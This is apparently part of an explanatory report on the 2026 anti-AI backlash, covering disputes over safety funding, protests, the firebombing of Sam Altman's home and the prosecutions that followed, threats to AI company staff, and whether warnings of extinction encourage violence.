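Critics have long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into both sides of the safety debate had polarised the field. She said politicians now either embrace AI safety or oppose it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

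Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this complaint in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about AI, and the headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

Hickok's complaint was mainly about legislators, who have limited time. California's record in 2026 is fairly reassuring. Governor Newsom signed SB 947 and the other laws on AI at work only three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when public talk of extinction was at its loudest. Unions had pushed for those laws for more than a year, and the alarm about superintelligence didn't stop them from being signed. It may even have helped by making politicians want to be seen acting on AI. Hickok's description fits Washington better, because the Trump administration treats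 AI safety as something to resist.

The objection applies most strongly to donors. A foundation that gives a million dollars to research on rogue AI can't also give that money to people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a job. For the past decade, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, while workers threatened by automation have had no comparable patrons and have mostly depended on union dues. If the donors are right about the size of the danger, their choice is defensible, but it still leaves less money for those workers.

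### Whether funded groups are manufacturing the panic

Leslie Eastman, a writer for the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, made a harsher criticism in the title of a September post, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026). Eastman called the marchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday a "small but vocal contingent". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of the technology.

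Safety groups pay for publicity. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. All the YouTube videos that ControlAI, a British non-profit, posted on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator got 1.6 million. At a Berkeley event for creators, Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, said one of his videos flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. It then reached 10 million views. He had found a basis for the word in Anthropic's research paper, but a viewer could reasonably feel that the title was meant to frighten them.

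By March, political groups that support AI companies had raised almost $200 million, more than twice as much as groups favouring regulation, according to Platformer. Meta alone planned to spend $65 million on the midterm elections, about 54 times what the Future of Life Institute's media programme would cost in a year. Neither side's funding shows whether the warnings are true.

The two halves of Eastman's criticism don't fit together very well. If rich donors were manufacturing street protests, they should have been able to bring more than two dozen people to Dreamforce. The critics also haven't shown that anyone paid for a crowd, which is different from paying for a video. The charge fits labour protests even less, because staff at Google and Meta wrote petitions about their own severance and keystrokes, which they knew about firsthand rather than from a YouTube video.

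After the July march, established outlets reported no San Francisco protest against the AI race that was as large, even though public interest in the subject had grown enormously. Weekday mornings and heavy rain explain only part of this. Many people who worry about extinction may stay home because they think a march won't stop it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now campaigns on AI risk, suspects that safety groups have nearly the opposite fault. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Anthropic got early investment from two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. The four Stop AI protesters whom police arrested at its doors in November did not share that reluctance, but their group is small, and the better-funded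 organisations have mostly preferred videos and declarations to blockades.

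## Violence, threats and executives' security

In April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. That attack and a few other incidents made executives' safety part of the argument about AI, although there is no sign that tech workers protesting over their jobs were involved. The four people police arrested outside Anthropic in November had blocked its doors without hurting anyone.

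### The attack on Sam Altman's home

A bomb set fire to an outside gate on 10 April 2026 but injured nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He was not a tech worker; Newsday (2026) reported that he worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended a community college. According to court filings, he had written that AI was a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction".

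Federal prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, attacked the house, then tried to break into OpenAI's building and threatened to kill the people inside. They say he was carrying a document in which he admitted trying to kill Altman, urged others to kill AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The law presumes him innocent.

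In April his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In May she blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", and said he had publicly advocated peaceful ways of dealing with the danger of AI. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems.

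By May, officials had not said whether Altman was at home during the attack. This may not matter much to the attempted murder charges, because in California a person can be guilty even if the intended victim is somewhere else. Prosecutors have to prove that Moreno-Gama meant to kill and took a direct step towards doing it. The document, if he wrote it, is strong evidence of intent. But California lets defendants use evidence of mental illness to argue that they never formed that intent, and Ward says Moreno-Gama was suffering from acute psychosis.

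#### The state and federal cases

Moreno-Gama faces two prosecutions, because California and the federal government can each charge someone over the same act.

| | State case | Federal case |
|---|---|---|
| Main charges | Attempted murder (two counts), attempted arson and attempted criminal threats | Attempted destruction of property with explosives, and possession of an unregistered firearm |
| Possible sentence | 19 years to life | 5 to 20 years for the first charge and up to 10 for the second |
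| Plea | Not guilty, on 5 May | None reported |
| Last reported step | Hearing on 8 July | First court appearance, on 1 May |

The firearm charge is for the petrol bomb, which federal law treats as a firearm. In *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), the San Francisco District Attorney said prosecutors would ask the court to hold the defendant without bail.

At the July hearing, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August after Moreno-Gama asked for more time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No trial or verdict had been reported in either case by early December.

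The court also heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for mental health diversion, which lets a California judge postpone a prosecution during treatment and dismiss the charges if the treatment goes well. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. Diversion would not end the federal case.

The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Domestic terrorism is not a separate federal crime, but the label can lead to a longer sentence. Prosecutors might find the label hard to apply. By their own account, the document was mostly about executives and investors, so they would have to show that he also meant to influence the government or intimidate the public.

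In June, police were also trying to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and she may have known nothing about his plans.

### The gunfire two days later

Early on 12 April, someone fired a gun from a car near Altman's home. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man on suspicion of negligently firing a weapon, and seized three guns from the house where they found the pair.

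Many headlines presented the gunfire as a second attack on Altman. Police said it had struck his home, but it was unclear whether anyone had aimed at it (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was a target.

The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a bullet can hit a house by accident. The choice of offence also supports OpenAI's version, since California has a more serious offence for deliberately shooting at an occupied home. OpenAI's denial is more believable because the company had strong reason to take a threat to its chief executive seriously. The shooting therefore doesn't belong in a count of anti-AI attacks unless evidence of a political motive emerges. There were no later reports of how the case ended.

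### An intruder at Anthropic and threats to staff

On 15 April, five days after the firebombing, there was an intruder at Anthropic. The timing was bound to alarm people who worked there. City offices get intruders for many reasons, including theft and mental illness, so it would be wrong to treat this incident as part of a campaign against AI without knowing the person's motive.

Threats were more common than attacks. The Wall Street Journal, which had seen police records of threats to AI company employees, reported in July that violent threats against the companies were rising and leading to real incidents. Hindustan Times carried the story as *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026). It appeared the day before Google's workers rallied in Mountain View, so readers could easily have seen the threats and the protests as part of the same thing.

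Police records are an uncertain measure of how fast threats are growing because they include only reported threats. After an attack on a chief executive's home, a company that used to delete abusive emails may start sending them to the police, so some of the increase may come from more reporting. The records could also miss many threats, since plenty of employees probably never tell the police about a frightening message.

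Most people who make threats never carry them out, but a threat can do harm anyway. An engineer who receives one at home cannot tell whether the sender is serious, and may move house or stop speaking in public. California treats a threat as a crime if it is specific enough to put someone in lasting fear for their safety, even if the person who made it never meant to act.

### How the companies protected their executives

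Altman already had considerable protection in April. On 10 April, security staff confronted Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's headquarters. On 12 April, guards at Altman's home heard the shot, and a surveillance camera recorded the car's number plate, which led police to the two suspects.

Public companies must disclose some of what they spend protecting their leaders, because US regulators treat security at an executive's home as a personal benefit. Alphabet spent about $8.3 million on security for Sundar Pichai in 2024, up from about $6.8 million the year before. Meta spent about $9.4 million on security for Mark Zuckerberg in 2023 and gave him another $14 million allowance to protect his family.

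These figures all predate the April attack on Altman's home, so big technology companies were already spending heavily on bodyguards before the backlash of 2026. Some of their leaders are among the world's richest and most recognisable people, and would need protection even if they had nothing to do with AI. The effect of the attack should first show up in the spring of 2027, when companies publish their spending for 2026. OpenAI is still private and doesn't have to publish its spending, and Anthropic went public only in November.

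Spending on chief executives' security is also a poor measure of how well other employees are protected. A company can give one person a driver and a team of guards, but it can't do the same for thousands of engineers. For them, protection mostly means controlling who enters the building, keeping home addresses private and having someone to call about a threat.

#### What executives said about AI afterwards

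Altman responded to the firebombing with a blog post calling on people to tone down their rhetoric against AI, The Next Web (2026) reported. The New Yorker had published a critical profile of him a few days before the attack, but it is unlikely to have been the cause. Moreno-Gama had checked into his hotel by 6 April, and prosecutors say he travelled there to kill, so he may well have formed his plans before he could have read the profile.

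Executives talked less about danger for a time, perhaps to calm people down, but they didn't keep it up. By the end of the year, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower progress and limits on AI, and they sounded more like the July marchers than they had in April.

### The reports that Anthropic was tracking activists

Cybernews and other outlets reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was building a system to track anti-AI activism. After the April intruder, a month-long hunger strike and repeated demonstrations outside its offices, the company had reason to want warning of trouble.

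How worrying such a system is depends on what it collects. A security team does little harm by reading public announcements of a march to know when to expect a crowd. Keeping files on people who attend is much more intrusive, because it treats a lawful opinion as a sign of danger. Some of those people might also be Anthropic employees, or want to work there one day.

The civil liberties objection is that people may stay away from protests if they expect a company to record their names. Research on government surveillance provides some evidence of this kind of effect. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that far fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism after Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Reading those articles was legal, and most of the readers who stopped had presumably done nothing wrong.

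American law gives protesters limited protection from monitoring by companies. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't stop a private company from compiling a list of its critics. Labour law forbids employers to spy on their workers' organising, which would cover a union drive at Anthropic but not a protester with a "Pause AI" banner who doesn't work there.

Tracking opinions is also a poor way to find violent people, because so few critics are violent. Suppose a system follows 10,000 people who have criticised AI companies, one of whom is planning an attack. Suppose too that it always identifies that person and wrongly flags only one in a hundred of the others. The security team would then have about 101 names, 100 of them harmless. Real systems are far less accurate. Looking for threats instead of opinions would give the team a much shorter list, and each person on it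 would be more likely to be dangerous.

Moreno-Gama might not have appeared on either list. If Ward is right that Moreno-Gama had publicly argued for peaceful measures, his posts would have looked like those of thousands of other people. Prosecutors say he emailed a version of his document to his former college on the day of the attack, which would have been too late for a tracking system to help much.

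### What ties the suspects had to protest groups

Moreno-Gama's only known link to a protest group is his use of PauseAI's Discord chat server, which anyone could join. PauseAI said he had joined about two years earlier, had posted about 34 messages and had no role in the organisation, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home*, an Associated Press story. That is roughly one message every three weeks, which suggests he was interested in PauseAI's cause but is little evidence that the group recruited or directed him.

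PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate about AI. PauseAI requires its protests to be peaceful, and Stop AI describes its blockades as non-violent. Stop The AI Race arranged a police escort for its July march.

In November 2025, Stop AI expelled one of its founders and told the police that he might be a danger to people who worked at AI companies. By the group's account, he had assaulted another member who refused him access to its money, and had said things that suggested he had given up on non-violence. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that month over a feared threat from him.

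Stop AI's critics can reasonably ask how someone so volatile came to help found it. But its members noticed the change in him and reported it, which an outside monitoring system would have struggled to do. This fits research on people who commit political violence alone. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 of them and found that in nearly two-thirds of cases, family or friends had known that the person intended to do something.

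The people best placed to prevent an attack are often those who share the suspect's opinions. They may be less willing to call the police or warn a company if they think the company is keeping files on them too. This gives AI companies a practical reason to keep talking to their critics.

#### How rare the violence was

Only the firebombing, among the April incidents, has a publicly documented anti-AI motive, and prosecutors have charged one person over it. By comparison, two or three hundred people joined the July march alone, and 4,500 signed the Google petition. All the arrests that reporters described at the 2026 San Francisco protests were for blocking doors.

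Many Americans share Moreno-Gama's reported fear. In a YouGov poll, four in ten said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, which would amount to more than 100 million adults. Even if a dozen of them had turned to violence, a security team would learn almost nothing about who was dangerous from the fear alone.

Executives have good reason to want guards, since even a rare attack can kill someone. But because such attacks are rare, they are a poor basis for judging the people who marched.

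### Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

Altman's appeal for calmer rhetoric assumes that the way people talk about AI affects whether a few of them turn violent. Someone who believes that a handful of executives are about to kill everyone on Earth may conclude that attacking them is self-defence. The court filings fit this explanation better than any other, since they describe a man who feared human extinction.

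A person who believes AI could cause human extinction and thinks about how to prevent it has strong reasons to reject violence, apart from the wrongness of killing. If an attack removed the head of one lab, the company would appoint another and its competitors would carry on. Violence would also make it harder to get the labs to trust each other and accept inspections, which a pause would need.

In survey experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors, such as politicians promising to "fight" for something, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. This suggests that campaigners should be careful with the language of war and enemies. It is weaker evidence against saying plainly that AI might be dangerous, because Kalmoe tested violent wording, not frightening predictions. He also measured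 attitudes, not behavior, and very few people who say they support violence ever commit any.

Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, psychologists who study radicalisation, argue that extreme opinions and extreme actions need separate explanations, because most people with extreme opinions do nothing violent and some people who become violent have only a vague understanding of the cause. Personal grievances, friends who are already involved and a wish for status can all matter more than ideology. Mental illness can also matter, and about a third of the attackers Gill and colleagues studied had a history of it.

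Another difficulty with blaming campaigners is that the labs' leaders have issued the same warning. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If the warning is true, people need to hear it, and asking just the companies' critics to keep quiet would leave the public with only the companies' version.

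### Whether talk of inevitability creates desperation

A rival explanation is that the industry bears more of the responsibility. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported the view that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can create desperation. Executives who say that AI will take people's jobs and that nobody can stop it are in effect telling the public that petitions and votes won't help. Someone who believes this and has a lot to lose may give up on peaceful methods.

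This is plausible, and it would explain why many people who don't worry about superintelligence are also hostile to AI companies. But the April attack is weak evidence for it. The published accounts of Moreno-Gama's writings mention extinction but not unemployment, and he was a student with a part-time job, not someone AI had put out of work. He may have felt that catastrophe was inevitable, but that is a different complaint from losing jobs to AI.

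Both explanations can also be true of the same person. A frightening prediction does the most damage when people are also told that nothing can be done. Campaigners who tell people they will all be dead in ten years, and offer no realistic way to help, could cause as much despair as an executive boasting about automation. The July marchers at least gave people a demand to support.

Only one attack is documented, and the suspect's lawyer says he was psychotic, so nobody can measure how much either kind of talk contributed. If the desperation argument is right, companies could reduce the risk by showing that peaceful complaints get results. Google had not publicly answered its employees' four demands months after they delivered them. There is no evidence that this drove any of them towards violence, and they kept organising after the rally.
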